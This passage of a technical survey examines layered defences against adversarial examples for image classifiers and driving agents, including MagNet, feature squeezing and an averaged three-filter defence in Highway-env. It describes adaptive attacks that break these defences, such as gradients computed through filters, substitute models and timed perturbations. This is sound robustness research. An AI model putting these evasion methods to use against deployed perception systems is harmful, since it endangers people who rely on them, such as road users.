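| ResNet, CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 90.83 | 88.58 | 91.60 | 91.71 | 92.45 | 92.89 |

DenseNet and ResNet are neural networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs, and DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network label it differently.

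In the first two rows, LID is the weakest detector but the better partner for OCSVM. On SVHN it added 1.3 points, compared with 0.12 for Mahalanobis. One likely reason is that OCSVM and Mahalanobis rescale the activity in almost the same way, and Craighero and colleagues found that these two detectors' scores were the most closely correlated. However, they plotted those correlations for the setting in the third row, where Mahalanobis was the better partner. Similar design only suggests that two detectors overlap, so the pair still has to be tested.

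The gains are also small given how often the detectors disagree. On SVHN, LID and OCSVM disagreed about 11,848 attacked images, but combining them raised the AUROC by only 1.3 points over OCSVM alone. This may be partly because each detector adds its own errors on clean images.

Craighero and colleagues found that combining all three detectors gave the best AUROC in 22 of 24 settings when they fitted the weights to the attack being tested. When they fitted the weights to FGSM and tested on the three other attacks, the combination was best in only 7 of 18 settings. In the worst case, a multi-step version of FGSM on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis alone scored 98 and OCSVM 96, but LID scored 31, worse than guessing, and reduced the combined score to 60. Adding a detector can therefore make a system worse when the weights were fitted to a different attack.

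Craighero and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks. They expected such different detectors to be hard to fool all at once.

### Dividing attacks by size

Two defences can also be chosen to handle changes of different sizes. Suppose the policy tolerates changes up to size r, and the detector reliably raises an alarm for changes larger than d. Together they cover changes of every size if d is no larger than r. Otherwise, changes between r and d can get past the detector and mislead the policy.

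If a car's policy tolerates position errors of up to half a metre and its detector flags errors above one metre, the gap runs from half a metre to one metre. Stronger robust training would raise r but reduce clean return somewhat, and a stricter threshold would lower d but cause more false alarms. For r and d to be valid, the policy must tolerate every change up to r and the detector must flag every change above d. Some detectors may have no d. The curvature test, for instance, looks for traces of the attacker's search, so a large change without those traces could pass it.

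Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, designed an early defence on this principle, for image classifiers. It works in three steps:

- One or more detectors estimate how far the image lies from normal images, and an alarm from any of them rejects it.
- A "reformer" rebuilds every image that the detectors pass, which should remove small perturbations.
- The classifier labels the rebuilt image.

MagNet's detectors and reformer are autoencoders trained only on normal images. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images worse than familiar ones, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction roughly measures how far the image is from normal. MagNet can also include a detector that runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and compares the results, which catches some attacks that the autoencoder reconstructs almost unchanged.

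The gap between r and d appeared in Meng and Chen's results on CIFAR-10. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at a range of confidence settings, with higher settings producing larger perturbations. The reformer did best at low settings and the detectors at high ones. In between, where the reformer was already weakening and the detectors were not yet reliable, the share of attacks that MagNet handled correctly dipped but stayed above 80%. Meng and Chen called the dip a "window of opportunity" for an attacker, although the attacker in this test was static and could not aim for it.

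MagNet also shows that false alarms add up. On CIFAR-10 it used three detectors with false-alarm limits of 0.5%, 1% and 1%, so together they should reject at most about 2.5% of clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.8 points, from 90.6% to 86.8%. The reformer probably accounts for most of the rest, since eight similar reformers without detectors lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points.

### Alarms on small changes

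When d is instead well below r, there is no gap, but the detector raises alarms on changes that the policy could have handled. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that tests should count these alarms against the detector. They give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to set its speed.

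Most earlier tests treated any rejection of an altered image as a success, which Chen and colleagues found could hide serious faults. One published detector for handwritten digits, tested with a budget of 0.4, rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the images, some change of 0.02 or less triggered a rejection. If an agent used such a detector, an attacker could trigger rejections almost at will and so control when the agent switched to its fallback.

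Their stricter measure uses a number α between 0 and 1. A classifier fails on an image if either of these is possible:

- a change of up to αε produces a wrong label or a rejection
- a change of up to ε produces a wrong label without a rejection

Here αε has the same role as r. Chen and colleagues also proved how much a classifier gains from being allowed to reject. Take any two-class classifier and make it reject every input within δε of the boundary between its classes. Its failure rate on the measure above is then no higher than the original classifier's error rate, without rejection, at this smaller budget:

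ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes ε′ the midpoint between αε and ε. For example, suppose a classifier must label images correctly under changes of up to 2/255 and may reject them under larger changes, up to 8/255. A starting classifier that withstands changes of up to 5/255 is enough. If the final classifier may reject every altered image, however small the change, the starting one only needs to withstand 4/255, half the full budget.

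Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that the factor of two also works in reverse. Anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of size ε could, given unlimited computing time, turn it into a classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by up to ε/2:

- If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label.
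- If the detector rejects it, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so a detector robust to ε must have labelled it correctly. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

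The search would take far too long to be a practical defence, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and later attacks broke many of these defences.

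For a layered defence, this means a detector can roughly double the range of changes the system handles, compared with the best classifier that could be built from the same data. Claims of a much larger gain deserve suspicion. The proof is about classifying single inputs, though, so the limit doesn't directly apply when an agent's detector also has earlier observations that the attacker can no longer change.

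### One input that passes every layer

Miss rates are averages over a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker doesn't draw attacks at random from that set. If a pair of detectors misses 2% of harmful perturbations, an attacker with a copy of the defence can try 100 harmful perturbations offline and use any that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will pass 87% of the time, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. An attacker who uses gradients to search can find one much faster than by guessing.

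A better measure against this attacker is the smallest change that succeeds. Suppose two detectors watch the same raw observation. Let δ_A be the smallest change that passes detector A and harms the agent, and δ_B the smallest that passes detector B and harms the agent. A change that defeats the whole system must do both, so:

smallest change that defeats both ≥ max(δ_A, δ_B)

The second detector can't make the attacker's job easier, but it may not make it harder. If the smallest harmful shift in the car's position is 60 centimetres with detector A alone and 90 centimetres with detector B alone, the attacker needs at least 90 centimetres against both. If the 90-centimetre shift that beats B also passes A, A has added nothing, however many other attacks it stops. If it doesn't pass A, the attacker must search further and may need 1.2 metres. If no harmful shift within the attacker's budget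 passes both detectors, the defence is complete.

This is why defences can do well on average and still give no protection. It also explains why defences that fail in different ways may still fail together, since one harmful input that defeats them all is enough. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, found such inputs for MagNet with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

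An attacker has a further advantage against an agent, because every step brings a new observation in which to search for a harmful change. An attacker who needs only one bad action can wait for a step at which an unusually small change is enough to cause it. An attack that must continue for many steps is harder, because it has to get past every layer of defence at every step.

The inequality also depends on both detectors receiving the raw observation and on the policy staying the same. If one defence alters another's input or changes the policy, the combination can be weaker than either alone.

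### When one defence undoes another

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan studied this kind of interference in image classifiers in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024). Most of their pairs combine defences against different dangers, such as altered inputs, tampered training data and theft of the model. They attribute conflicts to a later defence either removing a weakness that an earlier one relies on or overwriting the earlier one's changes.

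Watermarking is a defence that relies on a weakness. An owner can mark a model by planting a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer when it sees a certain pattern. The owner can then use the pattern to prove that a copy was stolen. Robust training weakens backdoors, so it can erase this proof.

Def\Con, their method for predicting conflicts, takes the two defences in the order in which they are applied and asks up to three questions:

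1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training?
2. If they do, does the later one change the whole model or all of the training data? If so, Def\Con predicts a conflict. If it changes only individual items, or nothing, the pair should be compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, does the earlier one use a weakness that the later one removes? If so, Def\Con predicts a conflict, and otherwise it predicts none.

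Duddu and colleagues first checked Def\Con on eight pairs that other researchers had tested, and it was right about seven. They then tested 30 new pairs on photographs of clothing and faces, counting a pair as conflicting if either defence became clearly less effective on either set. Def\Con was right about all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicting ones, a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 81%. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the missed conflicts, which raised the figure to 86%. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 36%.

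All three errors on the new pairs were conflicts that Def\Con failed to predict, and one involved robust training. After robust training, Duddu and colleagues pruned the model, deleting some of its parameters to remove backdoors. Accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 46% on clothing and from 37% to zero on faces, and no setting they tried prevented the drop. They suspect that the parameters that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness. Def\Con missed the conflict because it checks for overwriting only between defences at the same stage, and pruning comes after training.

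These success rates don't carry over to layered defences for agents, because Duddu and colleagues excluded pairs of defences with the same purpose and rejected detectors and filters that process inputs as not robust. The two causes of conflict they identified are still useful for working out what could go wrong.

### Possible conflicts in an agent

The following examples apply that reasoning to the car and are not experimental results. The car's detector again flags errors above one metre, and its policy tolerates errors up to half a metre.

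A corrector that runs before the detector can remove the evidence the detector needs. Suppose the corrector averages the last three position readings, and the attacker shifts every third reading by two metres. The average is then always off by 67 centimetres, which is too little for the detector to flag but more than the policy can tolerate. If the detector ran first, it would flag every false reading, but an adaptive attacker could switch to a constant shift of 90 centimetres, which gets past the detector in either order.

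Noise added for smoothing can raise the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose ordinary sensor errors follow a bell curve, and the one-metre threshold produces a false alarm on 1% of clean readings. If the system adds noise with the same spread as the sensor errors before the detector checks the reading, the false alarm rate rises to about 7%. Raising the threshold to 1.41 metres brings the rate back to 1%, but nearly doubles the gap between the largest error the policy tolerates and the smallest error the detector catches. The system could avoid this by running the detector before adding the noise.

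Robust training can also weaken a detector that depends on how the policy behaves. A penalty on changes in the action may flatten the loss around clean observations, leaving less of a difference for the curvature test to detect. Def\Con wouldn't predict this conflict, because it checks only whether the later defence harms the earlier one. The problem is simpler for AD³, which learns the usual order of an agent's actions. Retraining changes that order, so AD³ would need new recordings of clean episodes and a new threshold.

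## Three combined defences for image classifiers, broken in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They tried three combinations and broke all of them. The work is old now, and it concerns image classifiers rather than agents. But attackers who knew about the defences have also broken most later combined defences for classifiers.

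### The three combinations

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes running the classifier on several versions of the same image and comparing the class probabilities. One version has fewer colour levels, so small changes to many pixels round away. Another has passed through a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system flags the image if the probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold.

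Specialists+1, a design by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, uses 21 networks to recognise ten digits. Each digit has two specialist networks, one covering the digits that attacks most often confuse it with and the other covering the rest. A generalist network covers all ten. An attack meant to get a 3 classified as an 8 should fool some of these networks but not all, and the system treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack.

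He and colleagues built the third combination from three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong's detector is a second network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. Metzen's is similar but takes the activity in the classifier's inner layers as input. Feinman's measures how close an image's activity in the last hidden layer is to that of normal images with the same label. The combined system flags an image if any of the three detectors does.

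### Against static attackers

Early results for feature squeezing were strong. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with FGSM and JSMA. Their follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), used smoothing alone against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attacks and reported 98.80% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

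The final version of *Feature Squeezing* also shows what the combination added. Its authors set every threshold to aim for at most 5% false alarms, so the joint detector gets no credit for simply raising more of them. These are the shares of successful attacks detected, over nine to eleven kinds of attack:

| Images | Best single squeezer | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% (two colour levels) | 98.2% |
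| CIFAR-10 | 83.6% (median filter) | 84.5% |
| ImageNet | 81.6% (median filter) | 85.9% |

On MNIST, the two squeezers compensated for each other's weaknesses much as intended. Reducing the colours caught only 56% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks that change a few pixels a lot, while the median filter caught between 82% and 94% of them. On CIFAR-10, the median filter was already the best single squeezer against nearly every attack, so adding two more squeezers gained less than one percentage point.

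### When the attacker knew the defence

He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random from each set and dropped any that the classifier already got wrong. Their attacker knew the network's weights and every detail of the defence. They considered a defence stronger if successful attacks needed a larger ℓ2 distortion on average. The ℓ2 distortion is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

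The attackers used the Carlini–Wagner method. Rounding the colours blocks it because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. The attackers avoided this by optimising on the network without the rounding, and checking after each optimisation step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from many random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

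It worked on every image, with these average distortions:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 3×3 median filter | 1.29 | not tested |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours and 2×2 median filter, as a joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing gave almost no protection. On MNIST, fooling the joint detector took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone, a modest gain.

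Fooling the combined defence on CIFAR-10 took less distortion (0.601) than fooling colour reduction alone (0.945), probably because the attack on colour reduction alone was poor. An image that passes the joint detector has to get much the same wrong answer with and without colour reduction, so it will nearly always beat colour reduction alone. The 0.945 figure must therefore overstate the distortion needed. All of these figures are the smallest distortions that one search found, and a better search could lower any of them. The altered CIFAR-10 images were also more normal than the clean ones by the detector's measure, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

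Specialists+1 appeared to do better. The attackers needed an average distortion of 2.50 on MNIST to make the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit, 81% more than for a single classifier. Part of that increase may come from comparing two different kinds of attack. The baseline appears to be the 1.38 in the table, which is for an attack that could produce any wrong digit, whereas this attack had to produce a particular one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner needed a distortion of 2.05 to produce a particular wrong digit on an undefended network of their own.

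For the three joined detectors, He and colleagues treated "attacked" as an eleventh label, next to CIFAR-10's ten real ones. Its score was

(1 + D) · (highest score among the ten real labels)

where D is the largest of the three detectors' outputs and is positive when any of them raises an alarm. The eleventh label therefore wins exactly when the system would flag the image. The attackers could then run the standard attack and aim for any wrong label except the eleventh. The average distortion rose from 0.11 for the same network without detectors to 0.18, which they report as a 60% increase.

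Carlini and Wagner had already attacked these detectors one at a time on CIFAR-10. Gong's raised the distortion by less than 5% and Metzen's by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Feinman's didn't work at all on that dataset. The combination's percentage increase was somewhat larger than that of Metzen's detector, the best of the three, but the absolute increases were almost the same, at 0.07 for the combination and 0.06 for Metzen's.

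### Images that fooled more than one detector

He and colleagues suspected that an image built to evade one detector often evades the others as well. They built images against each detector separately and tried them on the other two:

| Images built to evade | Also evaded Gong's | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
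| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The two highest figures mostly reflect how weak Feinman's detector is on these images. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it rated 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images as more normal than the originals. The figures for Gong's and Metzen's detectors are more informative. Both detectors learn from the same kind of examples, and about half of the images that evaded one also evaded the other.

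That overlap can be only part of the explanation. The other half of the images did not transfer, so an attacker who knew about only one of the two detectors would often have been caught. An attacker who optimised against all three together still needed a distortion of only 0.18, because the attack only had to find one image that passed every detector.

### How much three failures prove

Three broken combinations don't show that every combination will break, and the component defences were also very weak. Smoothing gave almost no protection against this attacker, and neither did Feinman's detector on CIFAR-10, so each combination that included one of them relied almost entirely on its other defences. The experiments provide little evidence about combining two defences that each withstand an adaptive attack alone.

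A rise in the distortion an attack needs is also still a gain, and its value depends on how much distortion the attacker can add without being noticed. He et al. call the 4.76 for squeezed MNIST images "still very small". That is hard to accept, since it is a typical change of 17% of the full brightness range at every pixel, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that people begin to notice attacks on MNIST at 3.81. The description is fair for the joined detectors on CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.18 is a typical change of less than one brightness level out of 256.

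Xu and colleagues made a similar objection in their final version. They ran the attack by He and colleagues on their own MNIST network, with a detector threshold about a hundred times stricter, and it succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. When they clipped the perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. But the attack was designed to keep the total distortion small, not to limit the change to each pixel. Clipping its output afterwards is a weak test, and an attack optimised within the 0.3 limit would probably do better.

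They also varied the cut-off between black and white at random, which lowered the unclipped attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cut-offs at once raised it to about 47%, with larger and more obvious changes to the images.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed that standard attacks could also beat the joint detector without being adapted to it. The attacks only had to produce more confident mistakes or make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a repeated version of FGSM fooled the classifier and evaded detection on every image with changes of at most 0.07 per pixel. On MNIST, the same attack needed plainly visible changes of 0.9. All the successful attacks went well above the 0.3 limit there, so the 1% figure for MNIST still stands.

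He and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything, but a combined defence can also fail against one who knows less. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, the detector and reformer pair, without using the defender's own networks. They trained 32 autoencoders themselves and looked for images that fooled all of them. At least 99% of those images also fooled the real defence. The distortions were larger than for an undefended classifier, by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

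### Combined defences since then

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, but often did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks have to be fitted to each defence by hand.

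One popular idea was to combine many weak image changes at random. BaRT, for example, applies randomly chosen filters, rotations, colour shifts and other changes to copies of the image and pools the classifier's answers. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt it with 26 kinds of change. The attack BaRT's designers had used, which approximates the gradient of each change, left the classifier 52% accurate on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using exact gradients wherever they exist lowered that to 25%. Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned the defence to be as strong as they could make it and designed a better attack, which reduced accuracy to 6%. The tuned defence had kept 71% accuracy under the usual attack on random defences and 85% under AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

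The same pattern appeared two years later with a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced that to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence merges its predictions with a rule that hides useful gradients, so they computed the attack on a copy that used a plain average and applied the result to the real defence. The 11% figure was obtained after they corrected a bug, found by the defence's designer, that had allowed perturbations up to ten times too large.

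A corrector in front of a robustly trained network is closer to what designers of agents have in mind, and it did well against static attackers. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, Xu and colleagues measured 88% accuracy with colour reduction, 15% with robust training and 94% with both. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied nine defences that run an optimisation on every input, either to clean it or to adjust the network. Five of these were added to an already robust classifier. Under adaptive attacks, one made no difference and the other four lowered the classifier's accuracy by between 1 and 5.5 percentage points. The most damaging, an input purifier, lowered it from 49.3% to 43.8%, although its designers had reported 52.7%. The nine defences also made the classifier between 2 and 518 times slower, and at the upper end of that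 range it would be too slow to drive a car.

Combined detectors were still vulnerable in 2026. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar images that uses three signals: the classifier's confidence, the image's distance from a decision boundary, and whether the classification stays the same after small changes to the image. An attack designed to evade the detector left between 86% and 99% of images both misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. At least 99% of the altered images also evaded several other detectors that the attack had not targeted.

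The TriScore experiments also show that a defender could easily miss this. The attack has an adjustable weight on avoiding detection. On one network, the attack succeeded on 16% of images with the weight at zero, 99% at 0.5 and 31% at 2, so a defender who tried only a weight of 2 would have thought the detector fairly robust.

Correctors also share many weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks through one purifier and applied them to others, keeping the classifier fixed. At ε = 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across filters, compression and purifiers based on diffusion models (networks that remove noise in many small steps). This weakens the case for stacking several correctors or switching between them at random. Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks carry over from purifiers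 to robustly trained networks, so combining different families of defence remains the more promising option. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) offers some support, reporting that selecting between different defences can increase robustness.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), only robust training and randomised smoothing still withstand adaptive attacks, and both have serious limits. Smoothing, for example, typically guarantees protection only against changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

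Adaptive attacks may also be getting easier. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as simplified exercises, but only 9 of 51 defences in their original research code. AI coding has improved a lot since, so the second figure is probably out of date.

### What carries over to agents

The gap between static and adaptive results seems to carry over to agents. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers software agents that act on images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the only defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

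An agent can check a new observation against past ones, which none of these classifiers could do, so the results may understate how well combined defences can protect an agent. This advantage shrinks if the attacker has been altering observations since the start of the episode, because the past observations are then false too.

However, He and colleagues report averages over about 100 images, and someone attacking an agent can wait for a moment when a small distortion is enough. One of their CIFAR-10 examples against combined squeezing needed a distortion of only 0.117, about a fifth of the average. A 60% rise in the average distortion helps more against an attack that has to continue for many steps.

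In all three of the 2017 combinations, a flagged image also counts as a success for the defence, but an agent still has to act after an alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone might return to its base. But their detectors had false alarm rates of 4% to 8%, so a drone that makes several decisions a second would get a false alarm about every few seconds and keep turning back.

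## Averaging three input filters in a driving simulator

In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (July 2025), Adithya Mohan, Dominik Rößle, Daniel Cremers and Torsten Schön tested a combined defence on an agent that drives a simulated car. Three filters process each attacked observation in parallel, and the policy acts on the average of their outputs. On a simulated motorway, the attacked agent received more than twice as much reward with all three filters as with any one of them. However, the attacker didn't take the filters into account when computing the perturbations.

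### The three filters

The agent drives in Highway-env, the simulator used for RoAd-RL's Highway task. At each step it receives a five-by-five grid of numbers describing the traffic and chooses one of five actions: move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues trained a DQN policy for 6,000 episodes without attacks and then left it unchanged.

Each filter turns the attacked observation s̃ into its own estimate of the true one:

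- The noise filter adds a random amount between −η and η to every number, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
- The autoencoder is a small network trained on 5,000 clean observations.
- The principal component filter (PCA) keeps only the main directions of normal variation.

The policy receives the mean of the three:

ŝ = ⅓ · (s_noise + s_autoencoder + s_PCA)

It is hard to tell how much of the perturbation each filter removes. The autoencoder's narrowest layer has 64 units, more than the 25 numbers it receives, so it doesn't have to compress anything and could learn to copy its input, perturbation included. The effect of PCA depends on how many directions it keeps, which the paper doesn't give. If it kept 10 of 25 and the perturbation were spread evenly over all 25, about 63% of the perturbation's length would remain. The paper also doesn't give η, the size of the added noise.

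The clipping could matter more than the noise. If the attack pushes a value of 0 or 1 outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping restores it exactly. But by default Highway-env gives the positions and speeds of other vehicles relative to the agent's car, which makes many of the values negative, and clipping would turn those into zeros. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues don't say whether they changed that default.

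### Results on two roads

Each condition ran for 100 episodes in Highway and in Merge, a simpler task where the car deals with vehicles joining the road. The only attack was FGSM. The table gives the mean return ± standard deviation and the share of episodes with a collision.

| Condition | Highway return | Highway collisions | Merge return | Merge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 ± 20.99 | 0.03 | 11.93 ± 0.50 | 0.01 |
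| FGSM, no filter | 5.87 ± 4.13 | 0.50 | 2.90 ± 0.92 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, noise filter | 6.57 ± 4.77 | 0.25 | 7.85 ± 1.19 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 ± 4.86 | 0.24 | 7.83 ± 1.12 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 ± 5.34 | 0.26 | 8.07 ± 1.19 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, mean of all three | 18.38 ± 11.26 | 0.09 | 11.49 ± 0.28 | 0.02 |

In Highway, the three filters together recovered about half of the return lost to the attack, while the best single filter recovered 5%. The combined gain of 12.5 is about four times the sum of the three separate gains. In Merge, the combination recovered 95% of the lost return, compared with 55% to 57% for single filters.

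In Highway, the combination leads PCA by 11.2, which is too large to be due to chance in the choice of episodes, since the standard error of the combination's mean return over 100 episodes is about 1.1. The gains from single filters are much less certain, since they range from 0.7 to 1.3 and each has a standard error of about 0.6 or 0.7. All of these figures come from one trained policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary between agents.

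The collision rates are less precise than they look. Nine collisions in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 16%. The paper lists a "standard deviation" of 0.01 for this rate and 0.05 for the undefended agent's rate of 0.50, without explaining what these figures measure. They can't be standard deviations across episodes, because a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5.

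In Highway, each filter on its own roughly halved the number of collisions but barely raised the return. About three quarters of those episodes ended without a crash, yet the agent earned less than a quarter of its clean return. It may have avoided other cars by driving slowly, but the paper doesn't report speeds.

### Why the mean might beat every part

An average of three estimates isn't automatically better than the best of them. Let δ be the change the attacker makes and u the random noise. Leaving the clipping aside, the noise filter passes on the whole of δ and adds u, so the error in the averaged observation is

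ŝ − s = ⅓ · (δ + u) + ⅓ · (autoencoder's error) + ⅓ · (PCA's error)

If the autoencoder and PCA both recovered the true observation perfectly, a third of the perturbation would still reach the policy through the noise filter, so either the autoencoder or PCA alone would do better than the mean. The mean can outperform each filter alone only if all three make substantial errors that partly cancel.

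The car whose policy tolerates position errors of up to half a metre shows how this could work. Suppose the attack shifts the car's observed position by 90 centimetres. The noise filter leaves the shift in place, while the autoencoder and PCA remove it but each add an error of 70 centimetres by blurring the position. Each filter alone leaves an error that the policy can't handle. If the three errors are unrelated, however, the error of the mean is typically about 45 centimetres, and the car stays on the road. A fairly small improvement in the observation can therefore produce a large increase in the return. But if all three errors are in the same direction, the mean is off by 77 centimetres and the car crashes.

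The filters' errors in the experiment could well be in the same direction, because all three filters receive the same perturbation. If each passes on most of it, averaging can't remove the error they share. Their near-identical results are weak evidence of such a shared error, although filters with quite different errors could also get similar returns.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues hypothesise instead that noise breaks up small adversarial patterns, the autoencoder restores lost structure, and PCA moves the perturbation into a less harmful space. They also compare the average to a consensus, in which the other filters compensate when one fails. That describes a median better than a mean. If two filters are exactly right and the third is three metres off, the median is right and the mean is one metre off.

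Their experiments showed that the three filters together beat each one alone under FGSM, but they didn't test why. They never measured how close any filter's output came to the true observation, and they tried no pairs of filters. The most important missing pair is the autoencoder with PCA, which would leave out the noise filter, the one that passes on the whole perturbation. If that pair did as well as all three, the noise filter would be unnecessary. If it did much worse, the noise filter may help by preserving details that the other two blur.

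They also didn't run the filters without an attack, so we don't know how much filtering reduces performance on clean observations. Such a run would help to explain why, in Merge, the defended agent's return varied less under attack (0.28) than the undefended agent's did without one (0.50). The filters may be changing how the agent drives as well as removing the attack.

Attacking the undefended agent with a third of the budget would also help. If its return rose to about 18 in Highway, the smaller perturbation alone could explain the combination's success.

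### The attack ignores the filters

In the algorithm that Mohan, Rößle and colleagues give for their tests, each step runs in this order:

1. The attacker computes s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(π, s)).
2. The three filters process s̃, and the system averages their outputs into ŝ.
3. The policy acts on ŝ.

The gradient in step 1 passes through the policy π alone. It therefore gives the change that would most disturb an agent reading the raw observation, but this agent reads a filtered version. The attacker is static, even though it has full access to the policy's weights.

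To make the attack adaptive, the attacker would replace the policy in step 1 with the filters and the policy together. Writing F for the average of the three filters, the new attack is

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(π, F(s)))

Nothing in F makes this gradient hard to compute. PCA is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, the autoencoder is an ordinary neural network with about 23,000 parameters, and the noise filter passes changes to its input through unchanged, except where it clips. The attacker doesn't know which random noise the filter will add, but can average the gradient over many draws, and averaging the three filters already cuts the noise to a third of its size. Attackers wouldn't need to work around a gradient of zero, as they had to with the rounding in feature squeezing.

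The same mathematics shows where an attacker would look. For a small change δ, the change that reaches the policy is approximately

F(s + δ) − F(s) ≈ ⅓ · (δ + Aδ + Pδ)

P is the matrix that projects onto the directions PCA keeps, and A is the matrix of the autoencoder's derivatives. If δ lies within the directions PCA keeps, Pδ equals δ, so at least two of the three filters pass it on in full. The autoencoder should pass most of it too, since it learned to reproduce how real observations differ. For example, an attacker could make the car ahead seem slightly further away. Filters that removed this change would also remove a difference between real traffic situations that the agent needs to see.

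This means the defence has no obvious barrier against an adaptive attack, although such an attack might still fail because there may be no harmful change within the budget that also looks normal. In *ARB4WM*'s tests of image filters, recovery fell once the attacker computed perturbations through the filter. An attacker without a copy of the driving agent's filters could also train substitutes, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet.

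Mohan, Rößle and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and attacks without access to the policy. PGD would be a harder test, but it would still be static if it also computed its gradient through the policy alone.

### The same task in the 2026 benchmark

In these experiments, the undefended agent kept only 19% of its clean return in Highway under FGSM. A year later, two of the same researchers trained another DQN agent on the Highway task for the RoAd-RL benchmark, and it scored 0.969 under FGSM without any defence.

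The two figures measure slightly different things. Mohan and colleagues averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, so mild damage at smaller budgets could partly hide worse damage at the largest, but that damage can't have been very heavy. If one joins the returns at the five budgets with straight lines, the largest budget gets a quarter of the weight in the average. Even if the entire loss of 0.031 came from ε = 0.05, the agent would have kept about 88% of its clean return there, as long as the smaller attacks didn't raise the return.

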